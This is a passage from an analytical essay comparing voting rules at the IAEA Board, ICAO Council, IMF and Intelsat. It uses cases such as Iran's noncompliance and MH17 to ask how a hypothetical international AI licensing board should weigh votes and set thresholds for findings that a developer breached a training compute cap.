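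The arrangement broke down in June 2004, when Iran announced it would resume making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran returned to the suspension under a new agreement that November, then ended it in August 2005 by restarting its uranium conversion plant. On 24 September the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. According to Langenbach, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Venezuela cast the only vote against, Russia and China abstained, and India voted in favour although Iran had counted on its support. The first draft would have referred the case to the Security Council immediately, but the sponsors removed the referral to satisfy members who wanted more time for diplomacy. The Board referred the case in February 2006, 27 months after the Director General's report.

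The Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed sanctions in stages. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) records that Iran and the agency still agreed on a work plan in August 2007, which later settled most of the open questions, though not whether the programme had a military side.

USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* dates the second inquiry to 2018. It concerned man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. In September 2019 the agency's acting head told the Board that "time was of the essence", and two months later he called a special meeting to report that Iran was still not cooperating enough (U.S. government's *IAEA Board of Governors*).

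The Board then passed five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024, all calling on Iran to cooperate. IAEA (2023) noted no progress between the second, in June 2022, and the Director General's report that November. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance. Its resolution, IAEA (2025), cited Iran's repeated failure to give "technically credible explanations" for the particles and accused it of "sanitizing locations". Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

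| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Found Iran in noncompliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 5 June 2024 | Called on Iran to explain the uranium traces | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| 21 November 2024 | Censured Iran for not cooperating | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in noncompliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demanded information on enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
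| 10 June 2026 | Demanded that Iran declare its enriched uranium and let inspectors check it | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Referred Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The meetings are closed, so the counts since 2024 come from diplomats who spoke to reporters. Some counts total less than 35 because some members could not take part. In September 2026, for example, one state had lost its vote because it was behind on its contributions (ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026)).

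The June 2025 finding came about seven years after the inquiry began and almost exactly five years after the Board's first resolution. The referral took another 15 months. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, explains that the referral needed its own resolution because the Board had not included it in the finding. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, but DW reported at the time that the June 2025 resolution used the words "constitutes non-compliance".

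The formal procedure took very little of the seven years. The Director General sent the Board a detailed report in May 2025, and the Board made its finding within weeks. The rest of the time went to giving Iran further chances to explain and waiting for enough governments to lose patience.

Britain, France, Germany and the United States drafted the resolutions of 2025 and 2026. Russia and China voted against all six resolutions since 2024, joined by Burkina Faso on two and then by Niger on three. The abstainers in June 2025 included India, Brazil, South Africa, Egypt, Indonesia and Pakistan. Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa had all abstained in 2005, so of these four, only Russia and China moved to opposition. The yes votes rose from 19 to 23 between November 2025 and September 2026, but part of the Board changes every year, so the rise does not show that any country changed its position.

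Langenbach noted in 2005 that the Board almost always decided by consensus and had voted only twice in two decades. The Board has since voted on Iran six times in 27 months. After the referral, Iran's mission to the agency complained that the Board had again adopted a resolution "nonconsensually". The Board can act by simple majority when it lacks consensus, but the losing side can then say that the agency has taken sides.

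### The charge of politics

Iran called the 2005 resolution "illegal, illogical and politically motivated". In 2026 its ambassador called the referral a "political tool" (Gulf News). Iran, Russia and China said jointly that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. The four sponsors replied that they were only asking for what Iran already owed. Speaking for them after the referral, the American ambassador said that safeguards obligations "are not optional". The British ambassador had also said that the resolution of November 2025 asked for "no more than what Iran is already legally obligated to provide" (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

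The legal objection is weak. Under the Statute the Board "shall" report noncompliance that it has found, so it is odd that the Board waited 15 months. In 2006 Iran made a different legal argument, that the inspectors had never used the word "non-compliance". Goldschmidt answers that the Director General's report on Libya had not used it either. The reports on Iran and Libya both described breaches of the "obligation to comply", which he regards as non-compliance.

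Iran's objection to the voters' motives is stronger. The United States was at war with Iran when it co-sponsored the referral, and the Board's voting rules do not bar a state's enemies or allies from voting. Iran also has a fair point that it cannot safely open sites that other countries have bombed, but safeguards agreements provide for dangerous sites. According to Carlson, the state and the agency must promptly agree on another way for inspectors to do their work. The bombing also cannot excuse what the Board found in June 2025, because the unexplained particles and missing answers came before it. In this case the evidence would have supported a finding regardless of who voted for it.

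Iran responded to the finding by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges rather than returning to compliance. After the resolution of November 2025, it ended the agreement it had made in Cairo that September on how inspections would resume. Inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Esfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. More than a year later, the agency still could not say what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The bombing did more to cause this than the Board's vote, but a body that loses access to the evidence after finding a breach is poorly placed to end the breach.

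The referral may not achieve much either. Russia and China can veto any new penalty, and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility". The earlier UN sanctions had already returned in 2025 by a separate route.

### South Korea and Egypt

A better test of the Board's impartiality is how it treats states that have broken the same rules but have more allies. In November 2004 the Director General reported that South Korean scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared experiments. In February 2005 he reported that Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10%, and experiments in which its scientists irradiated and then dissolved uranium and thorium. Some of that work continued until 2003.

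The Board made no finding in either case. It endorsed a summary by its chairman, which in South Korea's case called the failures a "serious concern", and encouraged both countries to keep cooperating.

Goldschmidt thinks the South Korean and Egyptian cases were both plainly noncompliance. He grants that, unlike in Iran's case, there was no sign of military involvement and no grounds for concluding that either state had a policy of concealment, though some of South Korea's early actions could look like an attempt to hide past failures. South Korea had come forward itself, and the quantities were small. But he points out that the Board had not excused Iran for using only 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride to test centrifuges. He also gives political reasons for the outcome. South Korea was taking part in talks to end North Korea's nuclear programme, and the Board had not yet made a finding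 against Iran, whose violations were much worse. Egypt then probably benefited from the South Korean precedent and from the Board's wish not to class it with Iran.

Carlson is more charitable. He says that states can fail to declare material because of poor training, weak regulators or misunderstanding, and that all three were present in South Korea and Egypt. In his view, the Board can consider all the facts and be satisfied that nobody diverted any material.

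Libya's case weakens Carlson's defence. Libya admitted to a secret weapons programme, and in March 2004 the Board found it in noncompliance. But the Board also praised Libya's cooperation and referred the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only". No penalty followed, and the United States lifted sanctions soon afterwards. The Board had therefore shown, eight months before the South Korean case, that it could record a breach without punishing the state, and it could have done the same for Seoul and Cairo. Cooperation and small quantities are good reasons for a mild consequence, but they do not change whether a state kept its agreement.

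The Board was probably reluctant partly because a finding of noncompliance brings a referral to the Security Council, so a government that did not want South Korea referred had to avoid the finding. Leniency towards one state then became an argument for leniency towards another, and Goldschmidt says that Iran tried to exploit the inconsistency. An AI board would be similarly tempted to avoid a finding if its first case involved a well-connected developer that had admitted a modest breach.

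### Goldschmidt's remedies

Goldschmidt argues that the Board has been inconsistent, partly for political reasons, and has never settled what noncompliance means. He would first reverse the Board's presumption, so that it treats any special report the Director General sends it on one country as a report of noncompliance unless the report says otherwise. That would end arguments over wording. Some governments might object that the staff would then bury awkward cases in the agency's routine annual report. Goldschmidt thinks this unlikely, because the agency would lose credibility if a case it had played down turned out to be serious.

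He would also set deadlines. He argued that when Syria refused inspectors access in 2008, the Board should have given it 30 days and then asked the Director General to carry out a special inspection, which the agency can demand at undeclared sites.

His most ambitious proposal is that the Security Council adopt a binding resolution in advance, naming no country. Any state that the Board found in noncompliance, and that did not then cooperate fully, would have to suspend uranium enrichment, plutonium separation and other sensitive work for a time. Goldschmidt (2008), in *IAEA Safeguards*, adds a model agreement that would give inspectors wider powers in such a state. Under a second standing resolution, if a state gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT after a finding, the Council would treat the notice as a threat to international peace, and the state would have to give up the material and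 equipment it had received under its safeguards agreement.

The advantage is that the permanent members would have to agree to the rule before they knew which of their allies it would affect. Once the rule was in place, a veto could no longer protect a particular state from it, and any permanent member could veto its repeal. If the rule had existed in June 2025, Iran would have had to suspend enrichment as soon as somebody determined that it was not cooperating, without a new vote in the Security Council.

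That determination is the weak point of Goldschmidt's rule, because somebody has to judge whether a state is "fully" cooperating. The rule would also make governments more reluctant to find noncompliance. If they avoided calling South Korea noncompliant when the only automatic result was a report to the UN Security Council, they would try harder to avoid it if the result were a shutdown. The cooperation condition reduces this problem, since South Korea cooperated and would not have had to suspend anything. An AI treaty could copy that condition, so that a licensee that opened its records and stopped the disputed training run would face only the finding, while one that refused would also lose the right to train.

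### The aviation council as a court

The IAEA's Board votes on a draft written by its own members. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which is also made up of governments, can work more like a court. Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, lets the Council decide disputes between states. In March 2022 the Netherlands and Australia used it to bring a case against Russia over Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board.

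The Council received written submissions from the parties and held hearings over several sessions. Russia withdrew from the case in 2024, according to RBC-Ukraine. On 12 May 2025 the Council concluded that Russia was responsible and had broken the convention (Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025)). The American Society of International Law dates the formal decision to 30 June 2025. ICAO announced that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law". It was the Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute between governments.

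The Council reached its conclusion 38 months after the case was filed and nearly 11 years after the attack. On 18 September 2025 Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice. AP (2025) reports that Russia contested the decision on every ground, from the Council's jurisdiction to its findings of fact. Russia also said the appeal did not mean it recognised the decision.

Russia's complaint resembles Iran's. Russia said the Council had acted from "opportunistic political motives" and had relied on an investigation led by "an interested party", the Netherlands (Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025)). A body with its own inspectors is less exposed to the second charge, though Iran has also accused the IAEA's staff of politically influenced reporting. The hearings were slow, and the losing side still did not accept the outcome.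 But the Council made a finding against a nuclear-armed state, which the IAEA's Board, with its focus on states without nuclear weapons, has never had to do.

The Chicago Convention bars a state from voting on a dispute to which it is a party, but the IAEA's voting rules do not.

### The test case before the board

Suppose the 15 states in the test case use the IAEA's rules. The secretariat reports that the whole run exceeded the cap, and that the company calls part of it safety testing. A rival state asks for a meeting, which the board can hold three days later. The home state could first move that the board has no authority to interpret the word "training", since the rules require a vote on such motions before the proposal itself. It could also move to adjourn the debate. Both motions need a simple majority, so the six unaligned states would decide them.

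If all 15 states vote on the finding, it needs eight votes, which means the five rivals and three of the unaligned states. But some states may abstain, as between 8 and 12 of the 35 members did in the Iran votes. The unaligned states in the test case have good reasons to abstain, because the licence is ambiguous and the home state may retaliate. Within a month of the 2005 finding, Iran had banned imports from several countries that voted for it, and a home state with a leading AI industry could do more damage.

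Abstentions change the outcome, depending on how the board counts them.

| Unaligned states: yes, no, abstaining | Total vote | More yes than no (IAEA rule) | Majority of all 15 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 6 | 5–4 | Finding | No finding |
| 2, 1, 3 | 7–5 | Finding | No finding |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6–6 | No finding | No finding |
| 3, 0, 3 | 8–4 | Finding | Finding |
| 3, 3, 0 | 8–7 | Finding | Finding |

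Under the IAEA rule, if all six unaligned states abstain, the rivals win by five votes to four, and the licensee is in noncompliance although nobody has voted on the evidence. The rivals start one vote ahead, so the finding passes unless more unaligned states vote no than yes. Unaligned states that want to block the finding without voting no have to stay away. If all six did, only nine members would be present, one short of the two-thirds the board needs to meet.

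Requiring eight yes votes whatever the turnout removes that danger, but it gives every abstention the effect of a no vote, which favours the licensee. All seven Iran resolutions would have passed under the equivalent rule, since each had at least 19 yes votes out of 35. The rule would be harder to meet in the test case, where four of the 15 members are certain to vote no, compared with at most three of 35 in the Iran votes.

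Taking away the home state's vote, as the aviation rule would, is less fair than it sounds, because the finding would then start with five votes for and three against. Barring the state that brought the complaint as well would reduce the lead to one again. Neither change affects the other allies and rivals, whose votes are just as predictable.

The way the board puts the question matters as well. Suppose the home state kept the evaluators out, so that each government has to judge the company's claim for itself. There are two questions: whether safety testing counts towards the cap, and whether the company is lying about how much testing it did. A yes to either one means a breach. The governments might divide like this:

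| States | Does testing count? | Is the claim false? | Is there a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rivals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 unaligned | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 unaligned | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 unaligned | No | No | No |
| Home state and 3 allies | No | No | No |
| **Yes votes out of 15** | **7** | **7** | **9** |

If the board takes one vote on whether there was a breach, the licensee loses nine to six. If it votes on the two questions separately, the licensee wins both eight to seven and the board finds no breach. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. The IAEA's rules let any governor ask for separate votes on parts of a proposal, and if anyone objects, the board votes on whether to divide it. Governments that had worked out the likely votes would therefore fight over how to divide the question. The licence could prevent this by leaving the question of fact to the secretariat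 and letting the board vote only on what the licence means.

A clause like paragraph 19 would give the board another option when the home state refuses access. The board would vote on whether the secretariat had been able to verify that the run stayed under the cap. Since the secretariat plainly could not have done so without access, the unaligned states would find it harder to justify abstaining.

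Under the IAEA's rules, once the board rejects a proposal, it cannot reconsider it for four months unless two-thirds of those voting agree. If all 15 states voted, the sponsors would need ten votes to reopen the question, from the five rivals and five of the six unaligned states. Four months may be long enough to finish a training run. The sponsors would therefore want to be sure of their votes before calling the meeting, and might wait weeks to secure them, but a home state that expected to win would press for a vote at once.

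## Votes weighted by money, capability or size

On the 15-state board in the test case, the home state has one vote, the same as a country with no AI industry. A leading AI power might refuse to join on those terms. The IAEA gives advanced nuclear states near-permanent seats, but each seat still carries one vote. Weighted voting goes further and gives members different numbers of votes according to their money, technology or size.

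### How the IMF turns money into votes

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial crisis, using money its members pay in. Each member has a quota, which fixes how much it must contribute and how much it can borrow. The IMF calculates quotas with a formula that combines a country's output, its openness to the world economy, the variability of its economy and its reserves. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the Fund's unit of account) in its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member.

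Ethiopia has an IMF quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026). The quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes, and the other 1,452 are basic votes. The IMF lists the American quota as SDR 82,994.2 million, which gives the United States 829,942 quota votes. With the same 1,452 basic votes, it has about 16.5% of all IMF votes. Basic votes make up about a third of Ethiopia's votes and less than 0.2% of America's. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* puts American voting power at 17.43%, but that is the American share of quotas.

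If a member breaks its obligations, the IMF can cut off its loans, then suspend its votes, and finally expel it. The power to suspend votes dates from November 1992 and is set out in the IMF's *The Third Amendment*. Before then, the IMF had no step between cutting off loans and expulsion.

| Step | What the member loses | Majority required | Opposition that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of ineligibility | Access to the Fund's main pool of money | More than half of the votes cast | Half of the votes cast |
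| Suspension | Its votes | 70% of all votes | More than 30% of all votes |
| Compulsory withdrawal | Its membership | 85% of all votes, held by a majority of the governors | More than 15% of all votes, or half of the governors |

The Fund must wait a "reasonable period" between steps. Before each one, it must tell the member about the complaint and let it answer orally and in writing. If the Fund refuses to restore a suspended member's votes, it must explain in writing what the member still has to do. The Fund has suspended the votes of Sudan, Zaire and Zimbabwe, all of which had fallen behind on repayments. Those cases show that the procedure works against poor debtors, but they give little evidence of how it would work against a major power.

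Because the first step needs only a simple majority and does not lead automatically to the others, members can record a breach without deciding whether to expel anyone. The IAEA's Board did not have that option with South Korea, because a finding of noncompliance would have led to a referral to the Security Council.

### The American veto

The United States can block any decision that needs 85% of the votes, because the other members together have only 83.5%. At the 70% threshold, it needs allies with at least another 13.5%. According to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017), Japan had 6.16% of the votes and China 6.09%, so the three largest members together had less than 29% and could not have blocked a suspension.

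The United States can therefore use its veto to save any ally from expulsion, but it cannot block its own suspension by itself. Once the Fund suspends a member, that member's votes no longer count toward the total, so the other members could then expel the United States with 85% of the remaining votes. Such an expulsion is very unlikely, but the rule is useful to copy because it stops a member from using its weight to block its own expulsion.

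Weights are hard to change once members have agreed on them. The IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016) shows that changing the quotas also takes 85% of the votes, so the United States can block any reform that would end its veto. Members agreed in 2010 to shift quotas towards China, India and Brazil, but the US Congress approved the deal only in December 2015 (Lawder and Shalal, 2026). By April 2026, Congress had still not approved a further 50% increase in quotas agreed in 2023, although it would leave every country's share of the votes unchanged (Ranck and Smith, *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*).

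According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but its share of IMF votes is only around 6%. Many observers think this is part of the reason China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016 and where China has 26.4% of the votes. The IMF can keep working alongside a rival development bank, but a country that left an AI licensing body because its weight was out of date could train models above the cap without any supervision. Weights based on shares of the world's AI chips could also go out of date sooner, because those shares can change much faster than shares of world output.

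### Intelsat

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to build and own a global network of communications satellites, gave the United States much more control than the IMF does. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes its voting rules. Members invested capital, and their votes depended on their expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes at first, and a cap on new members' votes guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

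Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes on top of America's. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. For budgets, contracts, launches and a few other matters, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

The United States wanted weighted votes to preserve its dominance. It left the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations, partly because it expected them to favour one vote per country. It had the technology to go ahead without partners, but it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to accept ground stations. In return for favourable terms, it promised to renegotiate later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its share of the votes at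 40%.

Intelsat shows that a dominant country will share some control over an important technology if the first rules favour it. But its record is weak evidence about findings of noncompliance, because members voted on satellites, budgets and contracts rather than on whether one of them had cheated, and most decisions were unanimous.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The note is explicitly a tentative draft. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would agree not to train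 models with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project without its approval and oversight. The cap in the test case is also 10²⁷ operations.

Votes would be weighted by equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that respect the limit on training and do not attack members. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would get no votes.

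An ordinary decision would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes. The main proposal also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in the appendix, which is where enforcement is listed as a major decision, omits the founding-member condition.

Forethought's proposal gives the United States 52% of the votes but leaves open how to count equity without votes. If companies' shares are left out of the total, the American share rises.

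| Whose equity counts in the total | Total equity counted | American share | Could the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 100 | 52% | No |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

If all equity counts, the nine founders voting together have 67%, just over the two-thirds threshold. If companies buy the whole 23% and their shares aren't counted, the United States could take every major decision alone under the draft treaty, including enforcement and treaty amendments. Under the main proposal, it would still need five other founders. Anyone developing this plan should put the founders' condition in the treaty and specify the total used to calculate the two-thirds.

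However the total is counted, all the other votes come to at most 48%, so nobody could make a finding against a licensee that the United States wanted to protect. If the draft treaty dropped company equity from the total, the United States could also make a finding by itself against a Japanese or German licensee. A developer's nationality could then decide the case regardless of the meter readings, so the scheme would fail the test of impartiality.

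The proposal includes checks on the United States that do not depend on votes. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be on American soil. If the technology allows, the founders would also split the encrypted model between them, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed. These measures might stop an American takeover, but a kill switch is a crude remedy for a disputed count of operations, because it would let one government impose a penalty before anyone had established a breach.

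### Votes are not power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures influence by how often a member's vote changes the result. For each member, it counts the combinations of members that could pass a proposal but would fail to do so if that member left. The member's index is this count divided by the sum of all members' counts.

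Suppose four blocs, A, B, C and D, have 40, 25, 20 and 15 votes. The table lists every combination that can pass a proposal at a threshold of 51 or 70 votes and, for each, the blocs whose departure would defeat the proposal.

| Blocs voting yes | Votes | Decisive at a threshold of 51 | Decisive at a threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 65 | A, B | Does not pass |
| A, C | 60 | A, C | Does not pass |
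| A, D | 55 | A, D | Does not pass |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D | Does not pass |
| A, B, C | 85 | A | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 80 | A | A, B, D |
| A, C, D | 75 | A | A, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | None | A |

At a threshold of 51, A has six of the 12 marks, or 50% of the power, and the others have two each, or 16.7%. B has ten more votes than D but the same power, because each can pass a proposal either with A or with both of the other small blocs. The other three can still outvote A by 60 to 40.

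At a threshold of 70, A has four of the ten marks, or 40%, and the others have 20% each. A's index falls because A now needs two partners to pass a proposal instead of one, yet nothing can now pass without A's consent. The index does not distinguish between the power to pass a proposal and the power to stop one. A home state defending its licensee only needs to stop a finding, so if A were that state, it should prefer the threshold of 70 despite its lower index.

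The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic when members vote in blocs. On the board in the test case, it would give each of the 15 states the same power. But the five rivals always vote for a finding, and the home state and its three allies always vote against, so the result depends on whether at least three of the six unaligned states vote yes. An unaligned state decides the case when exactly two of the other five vote yes, which happens in ten of the 32 ways those five can vote.

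### Should the heaviest voters be the judges?

Weighted votes are meant to persuade the main AI powers to join. Without those countries, a licensing body would supervise few of the developers that matter. The Kyoto Protocol similarly suffered because the United States stayed out. Forethought argues that the United States should get a majority because the likely alternative is American domination without any international control. Weighted votes also let the body act quickly when its largest members agree.

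The objection to weighted votes is that the states with the most weight would usually be the licensees' home states. Members with the most votes can influence an institution even without using them formally. For example, several studies cited by the Congressional Research Service suggest that American allies tend to get more favourable IMF programmes. The conflict of interest would be even sharper on an AI board, because the member with the most votes would be defending its own national programme and not just a friendly government.

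The objection to weighted votes seems stronger when the vote is on whether someone has broken the rules. A country that pays for half of an organisation has a reasonable claim to half the say over its budget, but paying more does not make its opinion about a meter reading any more reliable. If a powerful state will join only if votes are weighted, the weights should apply to the rules and the money, and as little as possible to findings of noncompliance.

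### What the weights could measure

The choice of measure changes who has power, sometimes within a single organisation. The World Bank's *United States* shows that the United States had 16.05% of the votes in the bank's main lending arm in 2026, while its latest share in the arm that helps the poorest countries was 9.56%. For an AI board the differences could be much larger. The table uses invented weights for the test case and splits each unaligned bloc's votes equally among its six members. A finding needs more than half of all the votes, and the last column shows the result if the home state cannot vote.

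| Basis of votes | Home state | 3 allies | 5 rivals | 6 unaligned | Unaligned states needed for a finding | Needed if the home state cannot vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 7% | 20% | 33% | 40% | 3 | 3 |
| Investment | 40% | 20% | 25% | 15% | Impossible | 3 |
| AI chips | 45% | 10% | 35% | 10% | Impossible | None |
| Population | 10% | 8% | 42% | 40% | 2 | 1 |
| Exposure to harm | 10% | 15% | 25% | 50% | 4 | 3 |

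Weights based on investment reward the states that pay for inspectors, and money is easy to count. But in this example the home state and its allies have 60% of the votes, so the board would miss every breach by this licensee. The unaligned states have 15% of the votes but could never change the result. These weights also let states buy influence, and a rival could buy more equity just before a case came up. A treaty could prevent that by using the weights from the date of the first evidence.

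Votes based on chips would follow capability most closely and give states a reason to declare chips they might otherwise hide, since an undeclared chip would earn no votes. But they would also reward the build-up that a licence is meant to control. Taking away the home state's vote makes a false finding easier under this system, because the five rivals then have 35 of the remaining 55 votes and don't need to persuade anyone else.

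Population is easy to count and changes slowly, and weighting votes by it gives a voice to people who have no AI industry but would live with the consequences. But it would leave the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, little reason to join. In the test case, the rivals would need the votes of only two of the six unaligned states, which lowers the protection against a false finding.

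Weighting votes by exposure to harm has the best moral claim, because it gives the most say to the people most at risk from a missed breach. In the example, it gives half the votes to the states that judge on the evidence, and it requires the most support from among them. But exposure is hard to measure. Governments would have to agree on how badly an unlicensed model might hurt each country, perhaps by looking at how much the country depends on computer networks and how well it can defend them. Every government would have a reason to exaggerate its vulnerability, and the home state would point out that a false finding harms its economy most.

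Mixed formulas can reduce these problems. The IMF combines equal basic votes with votes based on quotas, and Forethought would divide its 10% for countries in good standing half equally and half by population. Another solution is to use different votes for different decisions. Intelsat's permanent agreements gave each country one vote in an assembly of governments and used weighted votes in a separate meeting of investors. An AI treaty could let such an assembly make findings and leave the budget, the cap and the licence fees to weighted votes. The home state would then have a large say in the rules but at most one vote on whether its own licensee had broken them.

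## Supermajorities, unanimity and vetoes

A board needs a rule on how many yes votes a finding requires, whether members' votes are equal or weighted. Governments that fear a false finding against their own developer will usually ask for more than a simple majority. A supermajority, such as two-thirds or three-quarters, makes a false finding less likely and a missed breach more likely. It also shrinks the blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal prevents a decision. Under unanimity, every member has a veto.

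### How a threshold trades one error for the other

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø 2026) gives formulas for this trade-off. The paper is about a hypothetical group of states that jointly own a powerful weapon as a military deterrent and must vote on whether to retaliate after an apparent attack. Retaliating is correct if the attack is real, but a mistake if it was a false alarm or if someone other than the suspected attacker carried it out.

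In the simplest version, each of *n* members has one vote. Each votes to retaliate with probability *p* if the attack is real and with probability *q* if it is not, and the group retaliates if at least τ members vote yes. The chances of a correct and of a mistaken retaliation are then:

R(τ) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

F(τ) = Σ C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Both sums run from *k* = τ to *n*. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*, and each term is the chance that exactly *k* members vote yes. On a licensing board, R would be the chance of a finding against a guilty licensee and F the chance of a finding against an innocent one. The chance of missing a breach is 1 − R.

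One of Aambø's examples has four members with *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.10. The formulas give these results:

| Yes votes needed out of 4 | Chance of a correct decision to act | Chance of a mistaken decision to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 34.4% |
| 2 | 94.9% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 73.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 31.6% | 0.01% |

Each extra vote required lowers both R and F, so no threshold minimizes both errors. Aambø scores each threshold by R minus F, which treats the two errors as equally bad. Doctors use the same measure to choose the cut-off for a diagnostic test.

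Aambø tried 14 combinations of *p* and *q* and seven ways of weighting the four votes. Equal votes scored 0.81 on average, and no scheme scored higher. Giving one member all the votes scored lowest, at 0.57. Unequal votes could beat equal ones when the members with more votes had better information, but they did worse when those members had poorer information. The best threshold was usually two votes out of four. That threshold led to retaliation after 92% of real attacks and 12% of false ones on average, excluding one combination in which the members were barely better than guessing. Aambø calls this majority rule, though a strict majority would need three votes.

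The model makes two strong assumptions: members' errors are independent, which Aambø calls highly unlikely in practice, and members vote truthfully on their own information. The four states also share an interest in getting the answer right. Nine of the 15 states on the licensing board do not share that interest, so the formulas can describe only the board's six unaligned states.

### The test case at different majorities

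Suppose each unaligned state votes yes with probability 0.8 if the breach is real and 0.2 if it is not, and nobody abstains. The five rivals always vote yes, so a finding that needs τ votes needs τ − 5 of the six unaligned states. If the breach is real, the chance that exactly three of them vote yes is C(6, 3) × 0.8³ × 0.2³, or 20 × 0.512 × 0.008, which is 8.2%. The same calculation for every possible count gives:

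| Unaligned states voting yes | Total yes votes | Chance if the breach is real | Chance if the licensee is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.006% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.15% | 39.3% |
| 2 | 7 | 1.5% | 24.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 9 | 24.6% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 39.3% | 0.15% |
| 6 | 11 | 26.2% | 0.006% |

A simple majority is eight votes, so the chance of a finding is the sum of the last four rows. That is 98.3% if the breach is real and 9.9% if the licensee is innocent. Raising the threshold removes rows from the sum, starting with the one with the fewest votes.

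| Yes votes needed out of 15 | Unaligned states needed | Real breaches caught | Innocent licensees condemned | Size of blocking minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 3 | 98.3% | 9.9% | 8 |
| 9 (three-fifths) | 4 | 90.1% | 1.7% | 7 |
| 10 (two-thirds) | 5 | 65.5% | 0.16% | 6 |
| 11 | 6 | 26.2% | 0.006% | 5 |
| 12 (three-quarters) | 7 | Impossible | Impossible | 4 |

Three-quarters of 15 is 11.25, so that rule requires 12 votes, and the rivals and unaligned states together have only 11. The home state and its three allies can therefore block a finding by themselves, whatever the evidence. Kyoto's enforcement branch also needed a three-quarters majority and still made findings, but its ten members served as individuals, and no group of them was committed to acquitting the accused.

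Barring the home state from voting makes a three-quarters majority possible. With 14 voters, that majority takes 11 votes, so all six unaligned states must vote yes, which happens in 0.8⁶, or 26%, of real breaches. The change makes no difference at the lower thresholds, because a simple majority still takes eight votes and two-thirds still takes ten.

How high the threshold should be depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely before the vote. Moving from eight votes to nine gives up 8.2 points of detection to gain 8.2 points of protection, which is worthwhile if a false finding is at all worse than a missed breach. Moving from nine to ten gives up 24.6 points of detection to gain 1.5 points of protection, which is worthwhile only if a false finding is at least 16 times as bad. Moving from ten to 11 is worthwhile only if it is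 at least 256 times as bad. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, a ratio that would support nine votes but not ten.

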